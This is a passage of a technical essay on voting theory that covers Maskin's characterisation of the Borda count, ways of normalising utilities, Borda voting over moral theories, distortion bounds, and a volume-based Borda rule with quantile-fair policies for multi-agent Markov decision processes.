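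Maskin illustrates why people want independence with a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primary. Forty percent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. If the Rubio supporters changed their ranking to Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich would win with 60 percent, even though no voter had changed their preference between Kasich and Trump. A rule that satisfies independence must rank Kasich and Trump the same way in both cases. The Borda count ranks Kasich first in both, by 67.5 to 57.5 over Trump in the first and 80 to 70 in the second.

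By Arrow's theorem, every rule that meets the other three conditions violates independence, so this fault is not specific to the Borda count. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The important questions are which changes in a third option's position can affect the result, and whether there is a good reason for them to do so. Adding or removing options, especially clones, raises related problems.

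### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition excludes useful evidence about how strongly agents feel. His modified condition lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on which of the two each agent prefers and how many other options the agent ranks between them. This allows the switch in the group of five to affect the group's ranking of A and B, because C moves out from between them. It does not allow the change in the Rubio example to affect the ranking of Kasich and Trump, because Rubio is never between them in the rankings that change. The modified condition therefore rules out plurality voting and, for similar reasons, runoff voting.

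An agent's ranking gives some evidence of how strongly the agent feels about x versus y. Suppose an observer knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z, so that any agent's utilities for them are equally likely to come in any order. If the agent ranks z between x and y, x and y have the highest and lowest of the three utilities. Otherwise, they have two neighbouring ones. The expected gap between x and y is therefore larger when z is between them. Maskin shows that the observer can draw no other conclusion about the size of the gap without knowing more about the distribution.

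His theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and three further axioms:

- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y in some agents' rankings, x can't fall relative to y in the group's, and a tie between them turns into a win for x.
- Ranking consistency: if several groups have exactly the same ranking, without ties, the option at the top of it also comes top when they merge.
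- Continuity: a small change in the shares of agents with each ranking can't reverse a strict group preference.

Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's version. Maskin says that, as far as he can tell, every standard voting method in use satisfies it, and that almost as many satisfy each of the other axioms except the modified condition. The modified condition is therefore the axiom that distinguishes the Borda count from other standard methods.

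Part of the proof applies directly to the group of five. Suppose five agents rank the options ABC, five rank them CAB, and five rank them BCA. Because agents and options are treated equally, A and B tie. Ten agents rank A directly above B, and five rank B above A with C in between. The modified condition requires a tie whenever this is so, including when all ten rank the options ABC. If one of those ten switches to BCA, positive responsiveness requires B to win. Nine agents then rank the options ABC and six rank them BCA, which is equivalent to three copies of the group of five.

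In this argument, one agent who ranks two options two places apart balances two agents who rank them one place apart in the opposite order. Maskin points out that none of the axioms compares the strength of different agents' preferences, but together they imply such a comparison. Anyone who rejects the comparison must reject at least one axiom, most likely the modified condition.

The case for letting the options ranked between two others matter is stronger than the case for letting only their number matter. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, the expected gap between first and second place out of three is twice the gap between second and third. An agent who ranks A, B, C then probably cares more about the difference between A and B than one who ranks C, A, B. The modified condition treats the two agents alike because neither ranks anything between A and B. Maskin answers that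 a group often chooses its voting rule before it knows what the options will be, so it cannot tell which gap is larger. This is a good defense of a standing rule, but a weaker one for a single decision about options the group already knows.

The claim that the modified condition prevents spoilers also depends on a narrow definition. For Maskin, a spoiler reverses the order of two other options by moving from the bottom of every ranking to the top of some. C doesn't fit this definition in the group of five, because no agent ranks it first. But A wins if every agent ranks C last, and B wins if two agents then move C up to second place, so most people would say that C had spoiled the election for A. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) concludes from Maskin's theorem that the Borda count is the only system that both measures strength of preference and avoids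 spoilers, which is true only of spoilers in Maskin's sense.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken Arrow's independence condition differently and reach a different rule. They combine their weaker condition, Coherent IIA, with five widely shared axioms and arrive at Split Cycle, a method based on majority votes that discards the weakest majorities in a cycle. In the group of five there is no cycle, so A wins. Arrow's theorem is a reason to relax independence, but it is not a reason to prefer Maskin's way of relaxing it to this one.

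Maskin's theorem also depends on its other axioms. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy the modified condition, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle but are not the Borda count. Maskin gives the formula for one of these rules, which fails only ranking consistency. Suppose 20 percent of agents rank x two places above y, 41 percent rank x one place above y, and 39 percent rank y two places above x. The Borda count puts x ahead, by 81 steps to 78 per hundred agents, but Gendler's rule puts y ahead. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuous population instead of a finite number of agents. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with an axiom that limits how much a small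 change in preferences can affect the outcome.

### What equal weight means

In the plain sum, every agent has the same influence, however strong its preferences are. Each agent gives out m/2 points in total, and its ranking can put one option ahead of another by at most 1 point.

Agents with equal influence can still do unequally well. When B wins in the group of five, two agents get their first choice and three get their second. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so if fifty-one agents always prefer one kind of option and forty-nine always prefer the other, the forty-nine lose every time.

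Equal weight is also a choice the group makes, and it can make a different one. The weighted form gives each agent i a weight wᵢ of zero or more and adds

S(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x).

The pairwise formula still holds if N(x, y) is the total weight of the agents who prefer x to y. In the group of five, suppose the two agents who like B best each have weight 1 and the other three each have weight w. A then gets 3w points and B gets 1.5w + 2, so A wins if w is greater than 4/3. At w = 4/3, the three agents hold two thirds of the total weight, which is the threshold Borda found for a guaranteed win with three options.

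The same threshold determines when one agent becomes a dictator, able to decide the order of every pair of options. A single step in that agent's ranking must outweigh m − 1 steps from everyone else, so the agent needs more than (m − 1)/m of the total weight. With ten options, that is more than nine tenths. Below that share, the others can sometimes overrule it.

Maskin mentions company elections as a case where anonymity is out of place, because shareholders' votes depend on how many shares they own. Weights can also stand for a person's degrees of belief in competing moral theories. The weighted Borda count satisfies all of Maskin's axioms except anonymity, but he notes that nobody has yet described all the rules that satisfy his axioms other than anonymity and neutrality. Even a group that wants equal weights has to decide who counts as one agent, because counting an agent twice has the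 same effect as doubling its weight.

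## Strength of preference and other ways to normalise

Adding up rank scores gives each agent the same influence, however much it cares about the decision. The drawback can be seen by assigning utilities to the agents in the group of five, where three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the three | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the two | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
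| Total utility | 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Total rank score | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

The Borda count picks B, which three of the agents consider barely better than their last choice, while adding the utilities picks A. If those three agents instead value B at 0.9, their rankings and rank scores stay the same, but B's total utility rises to 4.7 and B wins by either method.

An agent's choices between lotteries can reveal these numbers, but not how much weight its scale should get relative to another agent's. Each normalisation method sets that weight by a different convention.

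### Rescaling to a common range

The simplest convention sets each agent's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. If uᵢ(x) is agent i's utility for x, the rescaled utility is

(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(worst)) / (uᵢ(best) − uᵢ(worst)).

Choosing the option with the highest sum of these numbers is called relative utilitarianism. The utilities in the table are already in this form. Doubling an agent's original utilities has no effect, because the factor of two cancels.

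Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If the agents' and the group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group prefers one lottery to another whenever some agents prefer it and none prefer the other, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom. It requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when two agents have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. This makes all the weights equal.

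Karni and Weymark call two preferences equally strong when the differences in 0–1 utility between the options are equal. Each difference is the increase in the chance of getting its best option, rather than its worst, that the agent would value as much. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing these differences between people is a normative judgment, and that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. Someone who rejects the 0–1 scale will therefore reject the axiom.

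Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, build less into their axioms. They imagine a planner who makes choices for the group and ask how much of one agent's chance of its best option the planner would give up to raise another agent's chance by one unit. Three axioms constrain this rate of exchange:

- Separability: the rate for two agents depends only on those two agents' preferences. This rules out extra weight for an agent whose tastes are unusual in the group.
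- Invariance: the rate doesn't change when agents change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that every agent regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. This rules out less weight for agents with "bad taste".
- Anonymity: the planner treats all agents alike.

With at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms on a large set of possible preferences that Börgers and Choo construct for the proof. They present the axioms as a description of a planner's choices and take no position on whether planners should choose this way. Their work simplifies earlier results, including those of Dhillon and Mertens (1999), whose *Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

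Amartya Sen doubted that the 0–1 scale is any fairer than other scales. One could just as well assign 0 to each agent's worst option and scale that agent's utilities to add up to 1.

### Equalising the variance

The 0–1 scale depends only on an agent's best and worst options. Suppose there are ten options, which form 45 pairs. One agent gives five options a utility of 1 and the other five a utility of 0. A second agent gives one option 1, another 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. The first agent has a gap of 1 in 25 pairs, while the second has a gap of 1 in one pair, a gap of 0.5 in 16 and no preference in the other 28. The first agent will usually have far more influence on the result.

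Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an extreme example with moral theories in place of agents. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If both theories are given the same range, one lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001 percent.

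They propose dividing by the standard deviation instead, so that every agent's utilities have the same variance:

(uᵢ(x) − average of uᵢ) / (standard deviation of uᵢ).

Statisticians call the result a z-score. In the example with ten options, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so dividing by them scales up the second agent's utilities more than twice as much as the first agent's.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a normalisation that gives every agent or theory "equal say", which they define in two ways. The first starts from the fact that an agent with no preferences has no say. It treats an agent's utilities for m options as the coordinates of a point, so the agent's say can be measured by the distance from that point to the nearest point where all the coordinates are equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the utilities.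 If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say leads back to the 0–1 range. If it means the sum of the differences, equal say leads to a third method, based on the average distance from the median.

The second way is to give an agent a tiny amount of extra weight and ask how much it should expect to gain. The chance that the extra weight changes the choice between two options is proportional to the agent's utility gap between them, and the agent gains that gap if the choice changes. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance. Someone who counts only the chance of changing the choice should equalise the average gap instead.

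Variance normalisation is the only method that both arguments support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best. I think this is a reasonable case for choosing it over the 0–1 range, but a weak case for calling it the only fair method, because each argument also supports a rival method if one assumption changes.

### Measuring the gain over a random choice

*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another approach, max-mean normalisation, which sets the difference between an agent's best option and its average option to 1. This difference is what the agent would gain by choosing for itself instead of leaving the choice to a fair lottery over all the options.

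Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that max-mean normalisation gives different weights to agents with mirror-image preferences. Suppose one agent finds nine out of ten options equally good and the tenth terrible. Its average utility is 0.9 on the 0–1 scale, so its best option is only 0.1 above average, and normalising multiplies its utilities by ten. Another agent finds one option good and the other nine equally bad. Its average is 0.1, so normalising multiplies its utilities by only about 1.1. The first agent gets nine times the weight of the second for no obvious reason.

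A fair lottery also depends on how one counts the options. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, an online discussion among people working on AI alignment, considers a different baseline, the random dictator. This picks an agent at random and gives it its favourite option. Each agent's utilities are then divided by

(utility of its best option) − (its expected utility under the random dictator).

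Adding copies of an option makes no difference, since it doesn't matter which copy a dictator picks. Max-mean is a limiting case, reached when so many indifferent agents join the group that the dictator is almost always one of them and chooses at random among all the options.

The method can select a compromise. Suppose each agent has its own favourite, worth 1 to it and 0 to the others, and every agent values one further option at 1/2. With more than two agents, the shared option wins.

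However, it does badly in the group of five. The random dictator picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. If the three agents value B at 0.1, their expected utility is 0.64, so the method divides their utilities by 0.36. The other two expect 0.4, so theirs are divided by 0.6. A wins by about 8.3 to 4.2. If the three value B at 0.9 instead, their utilities are divided by only 0.04, and A wins by about 75 to 70.8. A's lead is the same in both cases, because each of the three expects to lose 2/5 of its gap between A and B, and dividing by this amount turns any gap into 5/2. When every agent's favourite is one of the same two options, the method amounts to a majority vote between them and ignores strength of preference, which was the reason for using utilities.

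### Why every method depends on the options

Suppose a fourth option, D, becomes available. The three agents value it at −9, on the scale where A is 1, B is 0.1 and C is 0. The other two value it at 0, the same as A. Nobody would choose D, but adding it changes most of the results.

| Method | B worth 0.1 to the three | B worth 0.9 to the three | B worth 0.1, with D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank scores | B | B | B |
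| 0–1 range | A | B | B |
| Equal variance | A | B | B |
| Max-mean | A | B | B |
| Random dictator | A | A | A |

On the 0–1 scale, D stretches the three agents' range from 1 to 10, while the other two agents' scale doesn't change. This raises the three agents' utility for B to 0.91, almost as high as for A, and B wins by 4.73 to 3. Equal variance and max-mean reverse the result for the same reason.

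The random dictator is unaffected because no agent ranks D first, but a different new option would affect it. In the case where the three agents value B at 0.9, one of the two agents who like B best might value a new option slightly more, at 1.1, while everyone else values it at 0. The dictator would then sometimes pick the new option, so the method would divide the three agents' utilities by 0.22 instead of 0.04, and the winner would change from A to B.

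A better formula can't remove this dependence. Börgers and Choo cite Sen's result that Arrow's theorem still holds when a rule can use each agent's preferences over lotteries. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* infers that no normalisation can respect unanimous preferences, avoid a dictator and be independent of irrelevant alternatives. The underlying reason, which Dhillon and Mertens quote in their abstract, is that if comparisons of strength must rest on preferences alone, the only evidence that one agent prefers x to y more strongly than another does is how each of them compares x and y with other options.

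The result also depends on which options are used to set each agent's scale. A narrow method normalises over the options in the decision at hand. A broad method fixes each agent's scale once, using all the options the agent might ever face, so adding an option to the current decision can't change the scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, because every narrow method can produce cycles, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. This happens because, with only two options, a narrow method takes into account only which one each agent prefers, so it becomes a majority vote. They also want to allow for a decision mattering a lot to one agent and little to another, which a narrow method rules out.

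MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, take the opposite view, though two of the three also worked on the article. They argue that a broad method gives little guidance in practice because nobody knows where an option stands among all conceivable options, but they say they are not confident about this. A sensible compromise for a group that makes many similar decisions would be to agree in advance on a list of typical options and use it to set the scales.

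### Moral theories as voters

MacAskill and colleagues consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a voter and weight its vote by the person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. Some theories may only rank options. On their reading, Kant's ethics places murder below lying, and lying below failing to help someone in need, without making either gap larger. For these ordinal theories they recommend the Borda count, using an argument that MacAskill first developed alone.

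In one of their examples, a judge must choose between convicting a man she believes innocent (A), ordering a retrial (B) and acquitting him, which would set off a deadly riot (C). She has 35 percent credence in a theory that ranks these A, B, C, 34 percent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 31 percent in one that ranks them C, B, A. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would convict. But she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and it wins the Borda count with 0.67 points, against 0.48 for acquittal and 0.35 for conviction.

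The retrial also wins both of its pairwise votes, so this example gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to a rule based on majorities. The reason is how the rules respond to changes in credence. MacAskill and colleagues describe a commander with four plans and five moral theories. Her rule picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, which is D. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now picks B, even though the theory that gained support ranks B below D. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can have this fault. The Borda count avoids it because extra credence in a theory that ranks D above B always helps D against B.

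They also argue that a common complaint about the Borda count, that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, doesn't apply here. A theory can't misreport its ranking, and a person who misstates it deceives only herself.

A cautious person might still object to how the method handles disagreement. If she is split evenly between a theory that ranks A, B, C and one that ranks C, B, A, all three options tie, though B seems safer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they favour risk neutrality when theories assign amounts of value to options, and that the same attitude should apply to rankings. This reply is less convincing than the rest of their case, because risk neutrality means counting a gain of two units as twice a gain of one, and a theory that only ranks options provides no units for measuring gains.

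Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who also works on moral uncertainty, similarly objects that the Borda count implicitly turns ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in a theory that ranks A, B, C and 40 percent in one that ranks B, C, A. The first theory puts A one step above B, and the second puts B two steps above A. The Borda count picks B because two steps at 40 percent outweigh one step at 60 percent. But neither theory implies that two steps in one ranking are worth more than one step in the other.

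MacAskill and colleagues describe the scores as a way of reaching a decision when the theories don't supply amounts of value, and deny that the scores stand for such amounts. One could add that counting pairwise votes gives the same totals without measuring any gap. This answers the charge that the method misdescribes the theories, but it doesn't explain why the number of options between A and B should matter to someone who thinks the theories have no strengths of preference. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists moral uncertainty among the problems where rankings may be all there is, since moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal". If so, the Borda count at least doesn't discard information here, whereas it does in the group of five.

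Tarsney's alternative is the uncovered set, which excludes an option only if another beats it in a pairwise vote and also does at least as well against everything else. In the 60–40 example this leaves only A, but it often leaves several options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager is choosing between three applicants and has credences of 30, 30 and 40 percent in three theories whose rankings form a cycle. The uncovered set keeps all three applicants, while the Borda count picks the one ranked first by the 40 percent theory.

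Tarsney also objects that the Borda count depends on how one divides up the options. If a person can stop a runaway train by flicking a switch, the result may depend on whether flicking it left and flicking it right count as one option or two. MacAskill and colleagues answer by giving each option a size, which is divided among the parts when the option is split. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign the sizes.

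For theories that do have strengths of preference, MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising the variance of each theory's values rather than using the Borda count. Suppose a person is split evenly between a theory that values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and one that values them at 0, 90 and 100. Under the Borda count all three options tie, although B is close to the best on both theories.

A person may believe in theories of both kinds. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively combine them in one step, by giving the rank scores of an ordinal theory the same variance as the values of a cardinal one. They reject working in stages, combining the cardinal theories first and adding the ordinal ones afterwards, because of cases like this:

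| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 4/9 | first | second | third |
| First cardinal theory | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second cardinal theory | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two cardinal theories share a scale, and together they slightly favour C. In the second stage they count as a single theory with 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the person stops believing the first cardinal theory altogether, the ordinal theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins, even though the discarded theory supported A.

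Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* nevertheless defends working in stages as the least bad approach. It argues that theories differ in more ways than being ordinal or cardinal. Some only sort options into permitted and forbidden, some have infinite values, and common-sense morality may be precise about some comparisons and vague about others. MacAskill and colleagues also report an example of Tarsney's in which their own one-step method has the same fault as the method in stages when the person is unsure about the facts as well as about morality. They tentatively propose calculating expected values over factual and moral possibilities together, although this would override any theory that rejects expected value.

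*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) tested Borda voting over ethical principles on data from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The method worked well on average, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the principles.

### Distortion

Distortion measures how much total utility a rule can lose by using only rankings. Many different utilities are consistent with the same rankings, and each gives a ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the rule picks. The rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible rankings and utilities. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks the best option.

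The classical results assume that each agent's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. In the group of five, B does worst relative to A if the three agents value only A and the other two value all the options equally. A is then worth 3⅔ in total and B only ⅔, so A is worth 5.5 times as much. A does worst relative to B if the three value all the options equally and the other two value only B, which makes B worth three times as much as A. Someone who wanted to limit the possible loss would therefore pick A.

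Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) report in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the Borda count has unbounded distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2006 when they introduced the concept. The earlier six-agent example, in which D wins the Borda count although everyone ranks it second, confirms this. If every agent values only its first choice, D is worth nothing to anyone, while A, B and C are each worth 2 in total.

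Plurality has a distortion of at most m², where m is the number of options. With n agents, its winner has at least n/m first places. An agent's first choice is worth at least 1/m to it, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m², and no option can be worth more than n in total. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can do better than a constant multiple of m². A bound of m² is a poor guarantee, since with ten options the best option could be worth up to a hundred times as much as the winner.

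Lotteries do much better when judged by expected total utility. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives their best possible distortion as proportional to √m. One simple rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and half the time it picks each option with probability proportional to its total harmonic score.

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines an instance-optimal rule, which finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for each set of rankings. For the group of five, this lottery picks A with probability 27/49, or about 55 percent, and B otherwise. Its distortion is 49/31, or about 1.6, compared with 3 for always picking A and 5.5 for always picking B.

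These guarantees also depend on a normalisation. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that assuming each agent's utilities add up to 1 is equivalent to allowing any utilities and dividing each agent's by their sum before adding across agents. Without some such restriction, a few agents might care enormously and the rest hardly at all. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that no rule can then guarantee a much better result than picking an option at random.

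Stronger guarantees are possible if we assume that agents and options are points in a space, and measure how bad an option is for an agent by the distance between them. For example, voters may prefer candidates with views close to their own. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best rule without randomness always chooses an option whose total distance from the agents is at most three times the minimum, however many options there are. But the distortion of every scoring rule, including the Borda count, grows without limit as options are added, even if only slowly.

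The Borda count has unbounded distortion, yet it gives good average utility when utilities are independent and uniform. Both results hold because the example with six agents requires every agent to care only about its first choice, which would almost never happen with uniform utilities. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) notes that distortion measures a rule's worst case, however rarely that case occurs. The Borda count's distortion becomes bounded if agents' rankings are noisy in a way that reflects their utilities, as *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves for one standard model. A group with no idea what its agents' utilities look like has more reason to worry about the worst case than one that has seen them in earlier decisions.

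## Ranking whole policies by volume

An AI system that acts many times needs a policy, and the agents it affects may disagree about which policy is best. The Borda count could settle this if each agent ranked every policy, but there are far too many policies to rank. A system with 243 possible situations and six actions in each has 6²⁴³ (a 190-digit number) policies that always respond to the same situation in the same way, and infinitely many more that choose their actions at random.

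Alamdari and colleagues found a way to rank policies without listing them. They treat each policy as a point in a geometric shape. To rank a policy for an agent, they measure the fraction of the shape's volume that contains policies the agent likes less, instead of counting those policies.

### Policies as points in a shape

The method starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. At each step the system is in one of a fixed set of states and takes one of a fixed set of actions, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has a reward function, which gives a number for every action in every state. The agents share the same states, actions and probabilities, and differ only in their rewards. An agent judges a policy by its return, the average reward per step in the long run. (A second version of the method gives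 earlier rewards more weight than later ones.)

The return depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Imagine a robot that spends each hour in one of two rooms and then either stays or moves to the other. Let a be the share of hours after which it stays in room 1, b the share after which it stays in room 2, and c the share after which it moves from room 1 to room 2. In the long run it moves back as often as it leaves, so the share of moves from room 2 to room 1 is also c, and

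a + b + 2c = 1.

These shares are the policy's occupancy measure. To get an agent's return, we multiply each share by the agent's reward for that state and action, and add the results. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every hour in room 1 and 0 for every hour in room 2 has a return of a + c.

The shares are never negative, they add up to 1, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. The points that meet these conditions form the state-action occupancy polytope. A polytope is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. For the robot it is a triangle, whose corners are the policies of always staying in room 1, always staying in room 2, and always moving. We can also work out the robot's behavior from any point. If it stays in room 1 after 30 percent of all hours and leaves room 1 after 10 percent, it leaves with probability 1/4 whenever it is there.

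### From rank to volume

Write Jᵢ(π) for agent i's return from a policy π. The agent's score for π is

Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)) = (volume of the policies whose return to agent i is at most Jᵢ(π)) / (volume of the whole polytope).

Like an ordinary rank score, an agent's score for a policy π is a probability, in this case the probability that the agent likes π at least as much as a policy drawn at random from the polytope. Ties need no special treatment, because the policies with exactly the same return as π have zero volume unless the agent is indifferent between all policies, and the method leaves such agents out. The Borda winner is the policy with the highest total score across agents.

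For the agent that wants the robot in room 1, let v be the share of time the robot spends there. The score is 2v² if v is at most 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − v)² if v is larger. Spending a quarter of the time in room 1 scores 0.125, half the time scores 0.5, and three quarters scores 0.875. The score rises fastest around the middle because most of the triangle's area lies there.

As with ordinary rank scores, rescaling an agent's rewards does not change the score it gives π, because the policies it likes less than π stay the same and fill the same part of the polytope. Rescaling does change the agent's influence on a sum of raw returns. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) finds a similar contrast where each agent in a network optimises its own policy against the others'. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution if the resulting group rule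 uses the size of rewards, but the contribution stays bounded however large the rewards become if the rule uses only comparisons.

Ranking by volume still assumes which policies to count and how much, just as an ordinary Borda count assumes equal weights. The volume also depends on how the designer describes the states and actions.

### Three agents and three actions

The smallest interesting cases have one state, three actions and three agents. With only one state, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle with the pure actions at its corners.

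Suppose each agent favours a different action, which gives it a reward of 1, while the other two give it 0. Its return is the probability x of its favourite action. The policies it likes better form a smaller triangle in one corner, with sides 1 − x times as long as the whole triangle's and therefore (1 − x)² times the area. The agent's score is the rest of the area:

F = 1 − (1 − x)².

Now suppose each agent instead opposes a different action, which gives it 0, while the other two give it 1. If x is the probability of the action it opposes, the small triangle contains the policies it likes less, so

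F = (1 − x)².

| Policy | Each agent favours a different action | Each agent opposes a different action |
|---|---|---|
| One pure action | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Even mixture of two actions | 3/4 + 3/4 + 0 = 3/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 3/2 |
| Even mixture of all three | 3 × 5/9 = 5/3 | 3 × 4/9 = 4/3 |

When the agents favour different actions, the even mixture wins and every agent gets the same score. When they oppose different actions, the three pure actions tie for first place, and each of them leaves one agent with a score of 0. The sum of raw utilities doesn't distinguish between the policies, because it is always 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Rescaling each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because they already do.

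The Borda count departs from this indifference because few points in the triangle give any one action a high probability, so an agent that already has a bad policy has few worse ones below it. In the opposing case, raising the probability of an agent's bad action from 0 to 1/3 lowers that agent's score by 5/9 of a point, while raising it from 1/3 to 1 lowers the score by only 4/9. Yet by the agent's own reward function, every extra percentage point of the bad action does the same harm. The scores make it look efficient to concentrate the harm on one agent, although nothing in the agents' preferences supports this.

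If the group breaks the tie by picking one of the three pure actions at random and taking it once, each agent has a one in three chance of getting the action it opposes, the same as under the even mixture. But the rule gives 2 points to whichever pure action is picked and only 4/3 to the mixture, because it scores the pure action after the draw and the mixture before any draw.

A group that cares about equality could use a rule that gives extra weight to the worse-off agents. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of such rules called p-means. The family ranges from the ordinary average of the agents' returns to the return of the worst-off agent, with the geometric mean in between. Every member except the ordinary average picks the even mixture in both three-action cases. Since it is hard to say which member is right, Kim and colleagues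 compute a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each, and leave the final choice to the people in charge. But these rules use the size of the returns, so they bring back the problem of comparing agents' scales.

Majority voting picks no winner when the three agents each favour a different action. Any policy loses to one that takes a little probability from one agent's favourite and divides it between the other two agents' favourites, because those two agents prefer the change. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) generalises the Markov decision process to allow for cyclic group preferences, which no single reward function can represent. In the opposing case, one pure action already gives two of the agents the best they can get, so no policy beats it in a majority vote.

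### Giving every agent or group a guarantee

As the opposing case shows, the policy with the highest total can leave an agent with nothing. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider rules that protect individual agents. They call a policy q-quantile fair if every agent gives it a score of at least q, and prove that a 1/e-quantile fair policy (1/e is about 0.37) always exists, for any number of agents and any preferences.

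The proof uses the polytope's centroid, or centre of gravity. The policies that give an agent the same return as the centroid lie on a flat cut through it. By an inequality that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960, a flat cut through the centroid of any convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. At least that share of the policies is therefore no better for the agent than the centroid. Since the same argument works for every agent, the centroid is 1/e-quantile fair. With ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact guarantee is

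q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1),

which is 4/9 for one state and three actions and falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows.

Alamdari and colleagues also show that no larger guarantee is possible, but their example contains an error. Each agent in it favours a different action, so with three actions the even mixture gives every agent 5/9, which is more than the supposed maximum of 4/9. The printed calculation measures the policies an agent likes better, not the ones it likes worse. The proof works if each agent opposes a different action instead. In any mixture of ℓ actions, at least one has a probability of 1/ℓ or more, and the agent who opposes it scores at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which equals the guarantee.

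Babichenko, Feldman, Holzman and Narayan introduced quantile fairness for dividing indivisible items in *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023). Each agent compares its bundle with what it would get from a random allocation. They showed that a value of 1/(2e) is always possible if a conjecture in combinatorics holds. Alamdari and colleagues noted that their own guarantee, 1/e, was twice as high and needed no conjecture. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran have since raised the figure for indivisible items to 1/e as well, in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026), though their result for the original definition still relies on the conjecture.

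The centroid does not depend on the agents' preferences, and there may be a policy that ranks in every agent's top 1 percent. The max-quantile rule finds the largest quantile q that a single policy can reach for every agent. For a given q, it calculates the return each agent needs and uses a linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation, to check whether any policy meets all these requirements. It then raises or lowers q and repeats the check. If several policies reach the largest q, the rule selects the one with the highest sum of returns, so that no agent loses return unnecessarily.

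A q-quantile fair policy also gets at least a fraction q of the best Borda total, because each of the n agents gives it at least q points and no policy can get more than n in total. The max-quantile policy is therefore a fallback with at least 37 percent of the best total, less a small error from the search. The bound is loose in the opposing case, where the even mixture is only 4/9-quantile fair but has two thirds of the best total.

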